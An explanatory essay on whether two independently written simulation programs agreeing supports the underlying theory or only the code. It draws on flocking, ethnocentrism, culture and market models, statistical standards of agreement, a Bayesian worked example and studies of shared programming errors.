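# Does Reproducing a Simulation's Results Test the Theory or Only the Code?

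## Theory, model, program and output

A computer simulation is a program that works out step by step how a system would behave if it followed certain rules. Scientists use simulations when experiments are slow, expensive or impossible, for example to study galaxies, epidemics, markets and crowds. Because the results are a program's output, other scientists can check them by running the program again, or by writing a new program from the published description and comparing the outputs. A match may show that the first program was free of serious mistakes, but whether it also supports the theory behind the program is a separate question.

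Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, use a flock of birds to explain how modellers check their work. They start from a sentence saying that each bird tries to align its flight with the birds around it and to get closer to those nearby, but not too close. A programmer turns the sentence into three procedures, named "align", "cohere" and "separate", runs the program and sees a flock on the screen. Suppose a second team, which has never seen the first program, writes its own from the same sentence and gets the same picture. Neither team has observed a bird, so it is hard to see how the second program could give anyone more reason than the first did to think that real birds follow the three rules.

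### From the target system to the output

The target system is the part of the world the modeller wants to represent, here a flock of living birds. The theory is a set of claims about how the target system works, for instance that a flock holds together because each bird reacts to its neighbours and none leads. The conceptual model is a description of the simulated system in words, equations or pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). It cannot run on a computer, and Wilensky and Rand point out that it therefore leaves some ambiguity about how inputs lead to outputs. An implementation is a runnable program meant to carry out the conceptual model. The output is what the program produces, along with the measures the modeller takes from it.

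Errors can enter at every step, starting with the theory, which may be wrong about the target system. The computer animator Craig Reynolds, who wrote the best-known early flock program, acknowledged such a mismatch in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds 1987). The simulated birds, called "boids", responded only to nearby flockmates. Real birds see much farther, and a turn can spread through a flock three times as fast as their measured reaction times would imply, perhaps because they see the turn coming and time their own to meet it. Reynolds thought the program modeled a fish school or a herd better than a flock.

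A conceptual model may also contain things that are not in the theory. Time in most simulations moves in steps, so the modeller has to decide what happens first within a step, and a theory about birds or people rarely specifies that.

The programmer then has to interpret the description. Reynolds's rules required each boid to avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity and stay close to them, but did not specify how attraction and repulsion should change with distance. In an early version, both were proportional to distance, and the flock bounced as if on springs. A version based on the inverse square of distance moved more naturally. The rules also did not specify what a boid should do when they conflicted. Averaging the three urges worked "pretty well" until a boid met an obstacle and two opposite urges cancelled out, so that it could fly straight on. Reynolds replaced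 the average with an order of priority. All these programs fit the one-sentence description of a flock. David, Fachada and Rosa (2017) therefore warn in *Verifying and Validating Simulations* that an apparent mistake in the code may be one of several possible readings of the conceptual model.

Wilensky and Rand found out how much such readings matter when they rebuilt Robert Axelrod and Ross Hammond's model of ethnocentrism. The model is agent-based, meaning that it simulates many individuals that follow rules and interact. Agents of four colours live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites. They help their neighbours or refuse to, and an agent that receives help becomes more likely to reproduce. In Axelrod and Hammond's program, most agents ended up ethnocentric, helping their own colour and refusing the others. Wilensky wrote a new program while Axelrod was giving a talk on the model, and at first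 it seemed to confirm the result.

In a closer comparison, an average of 76.3 percent of agents had the ethnocentric strategy in the last 100 steps over ten runs of the original program, compared with 67.8 percent for a corrected version of the new program. The new program let agents reproduce before they interacted, so new agents could not benefit from help before their first chance to reproduce. It also went through the agents in the same order at every step, which gave some of them first access to empty sites throughout the run. After Wilensky and Rand changed both details to match the original, the figure rose to 74.7 percent. Neither detail has an obvious place in a theory of ethnocentrism.

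Even a program that correctly follows its description can produce misleading results, because computers round numbers and divide continuous processes into steps. Reynolds's boids, for example, follow curved paths made of short straight moves, and running the simulation at a higher rate reduces the error. A numerical artefact is a feature of the output that comes from the method of calculation rather than the modelled process.

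Finally, people can misread the output. A graduate student who compared the two ethnocentrism programs for Axelrod thought a variable called "cc-count" was the number of times that two agents had cooperated, but it was the number of altruistic agents. The first comparison of the programs therefore used a different quantity from each.

### Verification and validation

Modellers divide the checks on this chain into verification and validation. Verification is checking that the implementation carries out the conceptual model. Validation is checking that the model represents the target system well enough for its purpose. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the distinction its best-known form in 1984, when he described verification as checking whether we are "building the product right" and validation as checking whether we are "building the right product".

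Many simulation modellers use a scheme by Robert Sargent that relates the target system, the conceptual model and the computerised model, or program. Verification checks the program against the conceptual model. In conceptual validation, the modeller checks whether the conceptual model's theories and assumptions are correct and whether it represents the target system reasonably for its purpose. Operational validation compares the program's output with the target system's behaviour. Sargent adds a check on the data that the modeller uses throughout.

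For the flock, verification means checking that the three procedures make the simulated birds align, cohere and separate as the sentence describes. Validation might begin with a look at the screen. If the dots look like a flock, the model has what modellers call face validity, which is a weak test. Wilensky and Rand would then compare measurements of real flocks with those of the simulated one, using quantities such as angular acceleration, the birds' average relative velocity and the size of subgroups.

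Agreement between two programs most naturally counts towards verification. David and colleagues hold that nobody should call a program verified with reasonable confidence until someone has replicated it or aligned it with an existing valid model. Some philosophers doubt that modellers can separate verification from validation in practice. Validation also depends on the modeller's purpose. A modeller who wants to predict a particular flock's movements needs a closer fit than one who wants to show that leaderless flocking is possible. Reynolds wanted convincing animation, so he could count viewers' immediate recognition of the flocks as a success.

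### Re-runs and re-implementations

A scientist can check someone else's simulation by starting from the program or from the description of the conceptual model. In a re-run, the scientist executes the original code again with the same data and settings. In a re-implementation, the scientist writes a new program from the description.

Re-running the published code can show that it produced the published figures, but it will also repeat any mistake in the code. In a re-implementation, a second programmer may make different mistakes, so a match is evidence that both programs implement the conceptual model correctly. Re-implementing a model also tests how clearly it was described. When Wilensky rebuilt the ethnocentrism model, he had to email Axelrod to ask when an agent's chance of reproducing returned to its starting value of 12 percent, because the talk had not made this clear.

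In 2009 the statistician David Donoho and colleagues pointed out a drawback of re-implementation: if the new results differ from the old, nobody can find out why without comparing the two sets of code and data in detail. In the ethnocentrism case, for example, Wilensky and Rand needed the original source code and a meeting with Hammond to track down the differences. They still advise others to make a first attempt before reading the original code, because a programmer who reads it early may copy it without noticing.

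One way to distinguish re-running a program from re-implementing it is to list what changes and what stays the same. *PRIMAD-LID* (2026) builds on a scheme that divides a computational study into platform, research objective, implementation, method, actor and data. When an outsider re-runs a program, the actor changes, and often so does the platform, the hardware and software it runs on. A re-implementation also changes the implementation, but keeps the research objective and, ideally, the method the same.

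Different fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses when they describe these checks. At a 2011 workshop on reproducibility, two speakers in a row gave opposite definitions. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces the phrase "reproducible research" to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required students to prepare their theses so that colleagues could rebuild every figure with a single command. Writers in that tradition say "reproduce" for repeating an analysis with the original code and data, and "replicate" for a new study with new data. Others make no distinction, and a third group swaps the two words, a usage Barba traces to a 2009 workshop paper in machine learning.

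The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to articles whose results others have checked, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020 to match other fields' usage (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means that a second group got the result with the authors' own materials, while the same badge from 2021 means that the group developed its materials independently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "replicability" for studies that each obtain their own data. A re-implemented simulation fits neither of the report's two terms well, since it has new code but need not involve any new observation of the world. *Rethinking Reproducibility in the Classical (HPC)-Quantum Era* (2026) still finds the usage inconsistent and often contradictory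 across disciplines. Wilensky and Rand always use "replication" to mean re-implementation.

### Three claims that a simulation can support

What a match is worth depends on what the scientist wanted to claim. David and colleagues distinguish theoretical claims, empirical claims and claims about what would happen in some possible world. For judging agreement between programs, a slightly different division is more useful:

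- A claim about output has the form "these rules produce this result".
- A claim about mechanism has the form "within the model, this feature is why the result appears".
- A claim about the world has the form "the target system behaves as it does for the same reason".

Reynolds reported that the three behaviours lead to simulated flocking. Boids released near one another soon head in roughly the same direction at roughly the same speed, and small groups join into larger ones. This is a claim about output, so it would be true even if birds had never existed. A second program that follows the same rules and also produces flocks is direct evidence for it.

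Reynolds also claimed that flocking depends on each boid having a limited, local view of its surroundings, which is a claim about mechanism. His evidence came from comparison with an earlier version, in which a central force drew every boid towards the middle of the whole flock, and the members of a widely scattered flock all converged on that point at once. Models of that kind also do not allow a flock to split around an obstacle, as real flocks do. To test a claim about mechanism, a modeller has to change the proposed mechanism and see whether the result goes away. A second team that only rebuilt the final version and watched it flock would not have tested the claim, however closely the two programs' outputs matched.

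Testing a claim about real flocks requires observing birds. Most flocking models had assumed that a bird responds to all the neighbours within some fixed distance. In *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues tested this assumption with stereo photographs of starlings over Rome's main railway station. They reconstructed the positions of up to 2,600 birds at a time in ten flocking events. A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom straight ahead or behind. This pattern fades for the second nearest neighbour, the third and so on, and the point at which it disappears indicates how many neighbours a bird responds to.

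The flocks differed in density, which made it possible to tell two hypotheses apart. The average distance to the nearest neighbour ranged from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. If birds responded to everything within a fixed distance, the number of neighbours that influenced each bird should have fallen steeply as flocks thinned out, because a distance that took in ten birds in the densest flock took in only one in the sparsest. Ballerini and colleagues found instead that the number stayed at about six or seven and had no significant correlation with density, so the fixed-distance rule fitted these starlings poorly. Ten flocks of one species at one roost are limited evidence for a general law of animal groups, and the researchers called for observations of other systems.

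They also ran simulations. With suitable settings and no disturbance, both a fixed-distance rule and a fixed-number rule produced cohesive flocks. The two teams with matching pictures could therefore have programmed the fixed-distance rule independently, agreed completely and still been wrong about starlings. The rules produced different results only when the simulation included something like a predator attack. Flocks under the fixed-distance rule then broke most often into five pieces, while under the fixed-number rule the most likely outcome was a single intact flock.

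A model can resemble real data even if its mechanism is wrong. In earlier laboratory experiments, crowded locusts marched in a more orderly way than sparse ones, as predicted by models in which each animal aligns with its neighbours. But crowding and order tend to rise together, so the experiments could not show which of them a locust responds to. In 2025, Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues separated the two by placing real locusts in a virtual swarm whose density and order they could set independently (*The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*). The locusts' alignment with the swarm depended strongly on its order but not significantly on its density. When the experimenters put a locust between two virtual bands marching in parallel, it mostly headed towards one of the bands, whereas an alignment rule predicts that it would march alongside them. Sayin and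 colleagues concluded that locusts do not explicitly align with their neighbours, which correctly re-implementing the alignment model would not have revealed.

### Goodhart's law and two separate worries

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated more generally, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a school's funding depends on exam results, teachers may drill pupils for the exam, and the results become a poorer guide to what the pupils know.

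The law does not cover everything that can go wrong with agreement between simulations. A separate problem is that agreement may never have measured the theory in the first place. Even if the two teams simulating flocks are honest, independent and indifferent to whether their pictures match, they will learn very little about birds from the match.

The other worry is that agreement may stop measuring even the code. If journals begin to reward successful re-implementations, the second team will have a reason to borrow the first team's code, to adjust its own settings until the flocks look alike, or to stop hunting for errors as soon as they do. The outputs will match more often, but each match will be weaker evidence that either program carries out the conceptual model. How the measure fails depends on which of these the team does, but in each case agreement was informative before teams began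 to pursue it, so only this second worry is an instance of Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Keeping teams strictly independent would remove this worry, but the field would still not know whether birds follow the three rules.

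## When two programs count as agreeing

Two flock programs that place their birds at random will not produce the same picture, and neither will two runs of one program with different random numbers. Anyone who says that two programs agree therefore has to decide which outputs to compare and how close they must be.

### Three standards of agreement

The standards most modellers use come from Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*:

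- Numerical identity means that both programs produce exactly the same numbers.
- Distributional equivalence means that, over many runs, nobody can tell the two sets of results apart statistically.
- Relational alignment means that outputs depend on inputs in the same way. If raising an input raises an output in one program, it does so in the other.

Numerical identity is the strictest standard, and a test for it detects any difference that affects the output, however trivial. Two independently written programs that use random numbers will almost never pass, because they would have to draw the same numbers in the same order. Even a single program may fail when run twice on the same machine with the same settings. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the programs differ in any way that matters.

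A test for distributional equivalence ignores such accidents and can detect a shift in the average or spread of a result. It misses differences in outputs that nobody compared and differences too small to detect with the available number of runs.

When the original authors published only graphs, researchers can often test only for relational alignment. This test can show that an effect goes in the wrong direction, but two programs may be relationally aligned even if one produces numbers ten times as large as the other's.

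Axtell and colleagues tried out their ideas on two models built for different purposes. In Axelrod's model of culture, each site on a square grid is a village with several cultural attributes, such as a form of dress or a religious practice. Villages copy attributes from their neighbours, and do so more often the more they already have in common. A run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and the modeller counts the culturally uniform regions. In the other model, Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape, agents also move, eat, trade and fight. The team switched off most of these extra behaviours, put in Axelrod's rule for cultural change and checked whether Sugarscape now gave Axelrod's results.

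Whether the two programs agreed depended on the standard. On a grid of 10 by 10 villages, both ended with exactly one region in every run for five of the nine settings, and the team found no significant difference over ten runs of each program for the other four. On a grid of 20 by 20, with forty runs each, Axelrod's program left an average of 16.25 regions and the modified Sugarscape left 9.23, a significant difference. Yet both programs produced fewer regions on this grid than on the smaller one, where the averages for the same settings were about 20. The programs therefore agreed on Axelrod's most surprising finding, that the number of regions eventually falls as the territory grows.

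The team had left one difference in place because it seemed small. Sugarscape worked through a shuffled list, so every agent acted once per round. Axelrod's program picked an agent at random each time, so some acted twice and others not at all. The team later reported that leaving this difference in place had affected the results.

### Six ways in which a re-implementation can differ

Wilensky and Rand list six ways in which a new program can differ from the original, starting with the one least likely to change the results:

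- Time: someone, possibly the original author, writes the program again later. A mismatch would mean that even the author could not recover the model from its description.
- Hardware: the new program runs on a different machine.
- Language: the programmer uses a different programming language.
- Toolkit: the programmer uses a different set of ready-made components for building models.
- Algorithm: the program carries out the same step in a different way, for example by updating the agents in a different order.
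- Authors: different people write the program.

A match is stronger evidence when more of these six things have changed, but a mismatch is then harder to trace. Wilensky and Rand changed all six when they rebuilt the ethnocentrism model.

They thought changing the hardware should make no significant difference. In fluid dynamics, where programs calculate how air or water flows, the machine and its supporting software can matter more. Olivier Mesnard and Lorena Barba tried to replicate their own group's results on the lift of gliding snakes, and described the attempt in *Reproducible and Replicable Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2017). The group had shared its code and data openly, yet the work took three years, four programs and hundreds of runs. The results were sensitive to the mesh of points at which a program calculates the flow and to the conditions set at its edges. Even the group's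 original program could give different results with a newer version of the software library that solved the equations.

### The ethnocentrism model

In Axelrod and Hammond's model, an agent's strategy settles separately whether it helps its own colour and whether it helps others, so there are four possible strategies, and only one of them is ethnocentric. Each time step has four stages:

1. An immigrant with random traits arrives at a random empty site.
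2. Each agent's chance of reproducing is set to 12 percent, and neighbours decide whether to help each other. Giving help lowers the giver's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the receiver's by 3.
3. The agents, in random order, get a chance to reproduce into an adjacent empty site. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, with a 0.5 percent chance of mutation in each.
4. Each agent has a 10 percent chance of dying.

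Wilensky, Rand and Hammond aimed for distributional equivalence on three measures, taken over the last 100 steps of a 2,000-step run: the percentage of actions that were cooperative, the percentage of actions consistent with ethnocentrism (helping an agent of the same colour or refusing to help one of another colour), and the percentage of agents with the ethnocentric strategy. Wilensky and Rand used ten runs because Axelrod and Hammond had reported ten.

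| Measure (average of ten runs) | Original program | New program, first comparison | New program, measures corrected | New program, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.47% | 88.09% | 86.97% | 88.71% |
| Cooperative actions | 74.15% | 79.65% | 80.01% | 76.77% |
| Ethnocentric agents | 76.31% | 69.14% | 67.78% | 74.73% |

They compared the averages with a t-test, which sets the gap between two averages against the variation between runs:

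t = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n the number of runs of each program. With ten runs each, a value of t beyond about 2.1 in either direction is significant at the usual 5 percent level. In the first comparison, t was −6.424 for cooperation and 4.127 for ethnocentric agents, so the programs clearly disagreed.

Rand first suspected the way agents interacted. In the original program, agents acted one after another, while in Wilensky's, both neighbours chose at once. Suppose two neighbours help each other. In the original program, the first agent's chance of reproducing falls to 11 percent when it acts, and its neighbour's rises to 15 percent. After the neighbour acts, both stand at 14 percent. In Wilensky's program, both go straight to 14 percent. Rand rewrote this part to match the original and the results stayed the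 same. He and Wilensky then proved that they always would, so comparing final outputs could not have revealed this difference between the programs.

Rand then discovered that the graduate student had misread the variables. Correcting the measures made the match slightly worse. Wilensky and Rand reported that the programs now differed significantly even on actions consistent with ethnocentrism, with a t of 6.017. But the averages and standard deviations they printed give a t of only about 1.6, which is not significant. The t values for the other two measures do follow from the printed figures.

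The remaining causes Wilensky and Rand found were the order of events and the unshuffled list of agents. The new program's order of events led to fewer births. Chance has larger effects in a smaller population, which helped to explain why the share of ethnocentric agents varied so much between runs. Before changing the list, they asked whether a good model should give the same results with or without shuffling. They decided that it need not, since real people do not act in a fixed order, and they shuffled the list as Hammond had.

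The final version still differed significantly from the original on cooperation (t = −2.817), but not on actions consistent with ethnocentrism (t = −0.296) or ethnocentric agents (t = 0.992). Wilensky and Rand nevertheless declared the replication a success, because the original paper's main claims concerned ethnocentrism and not the amount of cooperation. They acknowledged that the difference needed further study. Rand and Wilensky's shorter account of the same work, *Verification and Validation through Replication*, had described the final version as "statistically indistinguishable" from the original on all three measures.

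Calling this a success is defensible, but it assumes, among other things, that the exact level of cooperation is unimportant. Axelrod and Hammond had reported that cooperation remained high, and 76.77 percent is high enough to support that claim. In effect, Wilensky and Rand held cooperation to a looser standard than the one they had set in advance.

They also assumed that whatever caused the remaining gap had no bearing on ethnocentrism. The programs probably still differed somewhere, because chance would produce a gap this large between equivalent programs only about once in ninety comparisons. Helping determines which agents reproduce in this model, so a hidden difference that changes the amount of help could also change which strategies spread. That difference might matter more under other settings. The main claim was that ethnocentrism arises under a wide variety of circumstances, but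 the published comparison gives only one average for each measure.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

The other two measures passed, but this doesn't establish that the programs are equivalent. A t-test assumes that they are the same and checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. A measure can also pass because there were too few runs to detect a difference.

In the final comparison, the original program had 1.58 percentage points more ethnocentric agents than the new one. Given the variation between runs, any gap of up to about 3.3 points would have counted as agreement. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.8 to 4.9 points, so the data are compatible with no difference or with one of nearly five points. Wilensky and Rand recognised the problem and ran their own program 100 times. They reported that the results held up,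 but they still had only ten runs of the original for comparison.

In a starker example from Axtell and colleagues' comparison, Axelrod's program left an average of 3.2 cultural regions under one setting, while Sugarscape left 5.3, about two-thirds more. The difference was not statistically significant, because each program was run ten times and the results varied widely between runs.

The denominator in the formula shrinks as n grows, so more runs make a real difference easier to detect. A team can therefore make its programs more likely to pass by running them fewer times, which is an odd property for a test of agreement. With a very large number of runs, even a negligible difference becomes significant.

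A test of equivalence avoids both problems. The researchers first state how large a difference counts as negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. If Wilensky and Rand had chosen a limit of three points for the share of ethnocentric agents, their ten runs would not have settled whether the two programs agreed.

Another weakness is that a modeller who picks a few summary measures may miss the one that differs. Fachada, Lopes and colleagues (2015), in *Model-independent comparison of simulation output*, point out that one clear difference shows that two programs are misaligned, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that they are aligned. They developed a method that compares whole outputs instead of a few chosen measures.

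Suppose each program records the number of prey at every step of a run. The method puts the runs of both programs in one table, with a row for each run and a column for each time step. Principal component analysis then finds the patterns over time that account for most of the variation between runs, and gives every run a score on each pattern. If the programs behave alike, their runs will have similar scores, and the variation will be spread over many patterns. If they behave differently, a few patterns will often account for much of the variation, because those patterns reflect the difference between the programs. The researchers can then test whether the two programs' scores differ.

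Fachada and colleagues tried this on a model in which predators eat prey and prey eat grass. They compared a NetLogo program with three Java versions, running each thirty times. The first Java version was faithful to the original. The second, much like the early ethnocentrism program, did not shuffle its agents before they acted. It sorted them by energy instead. In the third, grass grew back one step too soon.

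For comparison, Fachada and colleagues also calculated 36 conventional summary measures, such as maximums and long-run averages. In one set of results, half of these differed significantly when the list was unshuffled. The long-run average number of prey did not (p = 0.206), so a modeller who had checked only that average would have accepted a program with a known fault. When they compared the whole series of prey numbers, they detected the fault with a p-value of at most one in a hundred million. With other settings, the unshuffled list caused larger differences than the wrong growth rate for grass.

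The method's result can still depend on which statistical test the researchers choose. When they combined all six outputs into one series, a test on the most important pattern alone did not detect the unshuffled list (p = 0.390), but a test on many patterns together did. Comparing whole outputs also cannot show whether a difference matters for the claim in question, and it requires the full output of both programs, which authors often do not publish.

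### A market model with missing details

Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) ran into most of these problems at once in *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, when they tried to rebuild a model that Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman had published in 2016. The model simulates traders on one or two stock exchanges. When there are two, news of the best price can reach ordinary traders late, and a faster trader may profit from the delay. Wah and Wellman ran 50,000 simulations for each experiment, but they published numbers only for the average gains of the ordinary traders and of the fast one, and showed everything else in graphs.

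Ratliff-Crain and colleagues compared their program with itself before comparing it with the original. They ran it 500,000 times per experiment, took one sample of runs to stand in for the published average and tested another sample against it. Because the code was the same, a test at the 5 percent level should have found a difference in about 5 percent of cases, but a t-test found one in 17.0 to 48.8 percent, depending on the experiment. One reason is that this form of the test treats the published average as exact, although it also comes from a limited sample.

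They replaced it with a bootstrap test. They drew 1,000 random samples from their own runs, each sample the same size as the original study, and found the range containing the middle 95 percent of the sample averages. They counted a published average outside this range as a mismatch. With this test, the program failed to match itself in only 4.7 to 7.8 percent of cases.

By this standard, their program matched the original in all three experiments with a single exchange. In one of them, the ordinary traders' average gain was 10,425 in the new program and 10,383 in the original. The two programs did not match in any experiment with two exchanges, and the gaps were larger when there was a delay. In the same market, with the shortest delay and no fast trader, the averages were 12,353 and 10,373.

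The team then turned to code that Wellman's research group had released for a later study. It matched the later study's averages in seven of eight experiments, but it did not match those of the 2016 paper even with a single exchange. It did contain a clue about when a trader should accept a price already on offer instead of posting its own, a rule the 2016 paper had described in two sentences. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues had assumed that traders would look at prices on both exchanges and pay the price they saw. In the released code, traders looked only at their home exchange and offered the full amount they thought the share was worth, which could leave them with no gain.

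When the team added this rule to their own program, its results came much closer, reaching relational alignment on most measures. Its averages still did not match in any experiment with a delay. The team also found an apparent bug in the released code, which treated every order as a purchase when deciding where to send it. Copying the bug made the match worse in most experiments.

The two readings of the rule lead to different conclusions about markets. Wah and Wellman found that splitting trade between exchanges had mixed effects. Under Ratliff-Crain and colleagues' first reading, splitting trade made trades faster in every experiment and left traders better off in most. They argue that this reading fits the published description better, because Wah and Wellman's paper says that traders can see prices from both exchanges. If they are right, the program that best matches the published results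 follows the published model less closely than the program based on the first reading.

### How often replication succeeds

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, which they say replicated 15 of 18 agent-based models at least to some degree. Grimm, Berger and colleagues' *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* was published in 2025 but is based on work done in 2009. Researchers rewrote each model's description in a standard format called ODD, programmed the model in NetLogo and tried to reproduce at least one main result, which took five days on average. For eight of the models, the original description lacked key information, such as parameter values or rules.

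Grimm and colleagues give inconsistent counts of their successful replications. In their text, they report that they reproduced the main results for 15 models, succeeded partly with two and failed with one. Their table lists 14 successes, two partial successes and two failures, and *Replicating models with NetLogo and the ODD protocol*, an announcement on the NetLogo forum, also gives 14. They therefore succeeded at least partly with either 17 or 16 of the 18 models.

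The figure is also not a success rate for agent-based models in general, because the researchers chose the models themselves and avoided very complex ones. As a warning about harder cases, Grimm and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Donkin and others, who rebuilt a fairly complex model in NetLogo and could not match the original by any of the three standards. When Donkin's team rebuilt their NetLogo version with another toolkit, the two versions did not match either.

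"Success" here meant that a main result was qualitatively the same. By that standard, Wilensky's first ethnocentrism program would have counted as a success even before anyone corrected the order of events or shuffled the list, because most of its agents were already ethnocentric.

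## The argument that agreement supports only the code

When two programs agree, by whichever standard their authors chose, it is tempting to regard the theory behind them as better supported than before. There is a short argument against doing so:

1. Both programs derive from the same conceptual model.
2. Their outputs depend on that model and on any programming errors, but not on how the target system behaves.
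3. The programs are therefore as likely to agree if the theory is false as if it is true.
4. Agreement is therefore no evidence for the theory.

The last step uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If T is the theory and A is agreement, then:

P(T | A) / P(not T | A) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(A | T) / P(A | not T)]

The left-hand side is the odds on the theory after the programs have agreed, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last fraction is how many times more likely agreement is if the theory is true than if it is false. If this fraction equals 1, agreement does not change the odds.

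By the same reasoning, a mismatch is no evidence against the theory. Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, gives an example. In 1991 James March published a model of how organisations balance exploring new knowledge against exploiting what they already know. Chanda and Miller programmed the model from the published text and could not reproduce March's graphs. They obtained March's code and found three features that the text either left out or described differently. When they removed these features, March's theoretical findings became stronger.

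### Which link each check tests

Chanda uses a notation that helps to show how far each kind of check reaches. C is the published text describing the conceptual model, I is the original code, and G is the graphs or numbers that the code produced. A second researcher who works only from the text writes new code, I∗, which produces G∗:

C → I → G

C → I∗ → G∗

A researcher can also read the original code and summarise in plain language what it does. Chanda calls this summary C∗.

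| Check | What the researcher compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run | G with the output of running I again | I → G |
| Reading the code | C with C∗ | C → I |
| Re-implementation | G with G∗ | C → I and C → I∗ together |
| Comparison with data | G with observations of the target system | The theory, C, I and G together |

A re-run repeats any mistake in the code, so it does not test even the link from C to I. It tests only the link from I to G. Chanda thinks this link rarely fails unless computers differ in how they round numbers or generate random ones, but the trouble Mesnard and Barba had with a newer software library suggests that it fails more easily in fluid dynamics.

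The last row is an addition to Chanda's scheme, which has no letter for the theory or the target system. Chanda says that the method does not cover whether a model's assumptions suit the phenomenon, and that judging this takes considerable knowledge of the subject.

If G and G∗ match, both programs may follow the text, or both may depart from it in the same way. Chanda does not regard the second possibility as a danger. On this view, a faulty model can never pass by mistake, though a sound one may go unverified if a tired re-implementer gives up. Experiments on shared programming errors suggest that this view is too optimistic.

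### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the theory has a 0.5 probability of being true, and each program has a 0.8 probability of being correct, meaning that it follows the conceptual model. The programmers make mistakes independently. Two correct programs always agree, and any other pair agrees with a probability of 0.05.

| Program 1 | Program 2 | Probability of this pair | Chance that the pair agrees | Probability of this pair and agreement |
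|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.64 | 1 | 0.640 |
| Correct | Faulty | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Faulty | Correct | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Faulty | Faulty | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 0.658, the overall chance of agreement. Program 1 is correct in the first two rows, which account for 0.648 of that total. Agreement therefore raises the chance that program 1 is correct from 0.80 to 0.648/0.658, or about 0.985. The theory appears nowhere in the table, so its probability is still 0.5. If someone had re-run program 1 and got the same output, even the chance that the program was correct would have stayed at 0.80.

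Now suppose that a researcher compares program 1's output with data from the target system. The output fits the data with a probability of:

- 0.9 if the code is correct and the theory is true
- 0.3 if the code is correct and the theory is false
- 0.2 if the code is faulty

Without a second program, the chance of a fit is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 if the theory is true, and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28 if it is false. A fit therefore raises the probability of the theory from 0.5 to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.28), or about 0.731.

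If the two programs have also agreed, 0.985 replaces 0.8 in these sums, and the theory's probability rises to about 0.749. So agreement helps the theory a little, but only by making the comparison with data more trustworthy. Even if the researcher were certain that the code was correct, the theory's probability would reach only 0.75, so a third or a tenth matching program could add almost nothing.

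In this example, agreement between programs matters more when the output does not fit the data. With one program, a poor fit lowers the theory's probability only from 0.5 to 0.25, because a programming error might explain the misfit. If a second program has agreed with the first, that explanation is much less plausible, and the theory's probability falls to about 0.136. Whether or not the output fits, agreement strengthens whatever the data already indicated.

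### How the target system can affect agreement

Agreement between two programs is not evidence for the theory even when the simulations take real data as input, such as rainfall records or a street map. Their outputs then depend on the world, but two programs that read the same rainfall records are as likely to agree if their theory of how farmers respond to drought is false as if it is true.

An exception can arise when programmers look at data while debugging. If the theory is true, a mistake in the code will often make the output miss the data, and the programmer will look for the cause. If the theory is false, the data are a poor guide, and may even lead the programmer to "correct" code that was right. Programs would then be correct more often, and so agree more often, when the theory is true. If each program is correct with a probability of 0.9 under a true theory and 0.7 under a false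 one, agreement alone would raise the theory's probability from 0.5 to about 0.61. But this support comes from the data, so anyone who has already counted the theory's fit to the same data should not count it again.

### Shared mistakes

The worked example also assumed that programmers make their mistakes independently. Safety engineers have studied this assumption since the 1980s because some critical systems relied on it. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs that controlled its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used paired programs for signals. Some engineers proposed running two programs on many test cases and treating the output as correct whenever the programs agreed.

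Knight and Leveson pointed out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that two earlier experiments had taken agreement between two programs as proof of correctness. Those experiments could not have detected a mistake that both programs shared.

In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence problem. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

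Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

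The pattern is even clearer in some individual pairs. If two programs independently fail F₁ and F₂ out of N tests, they should have about F₁ × F₂ / N failures in common. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed 936. The formula gives 0.3 for this pair, so independent failures would probably have produced no overlap. The Irvine program failed all 323 of the tests that the Virginia program failed.

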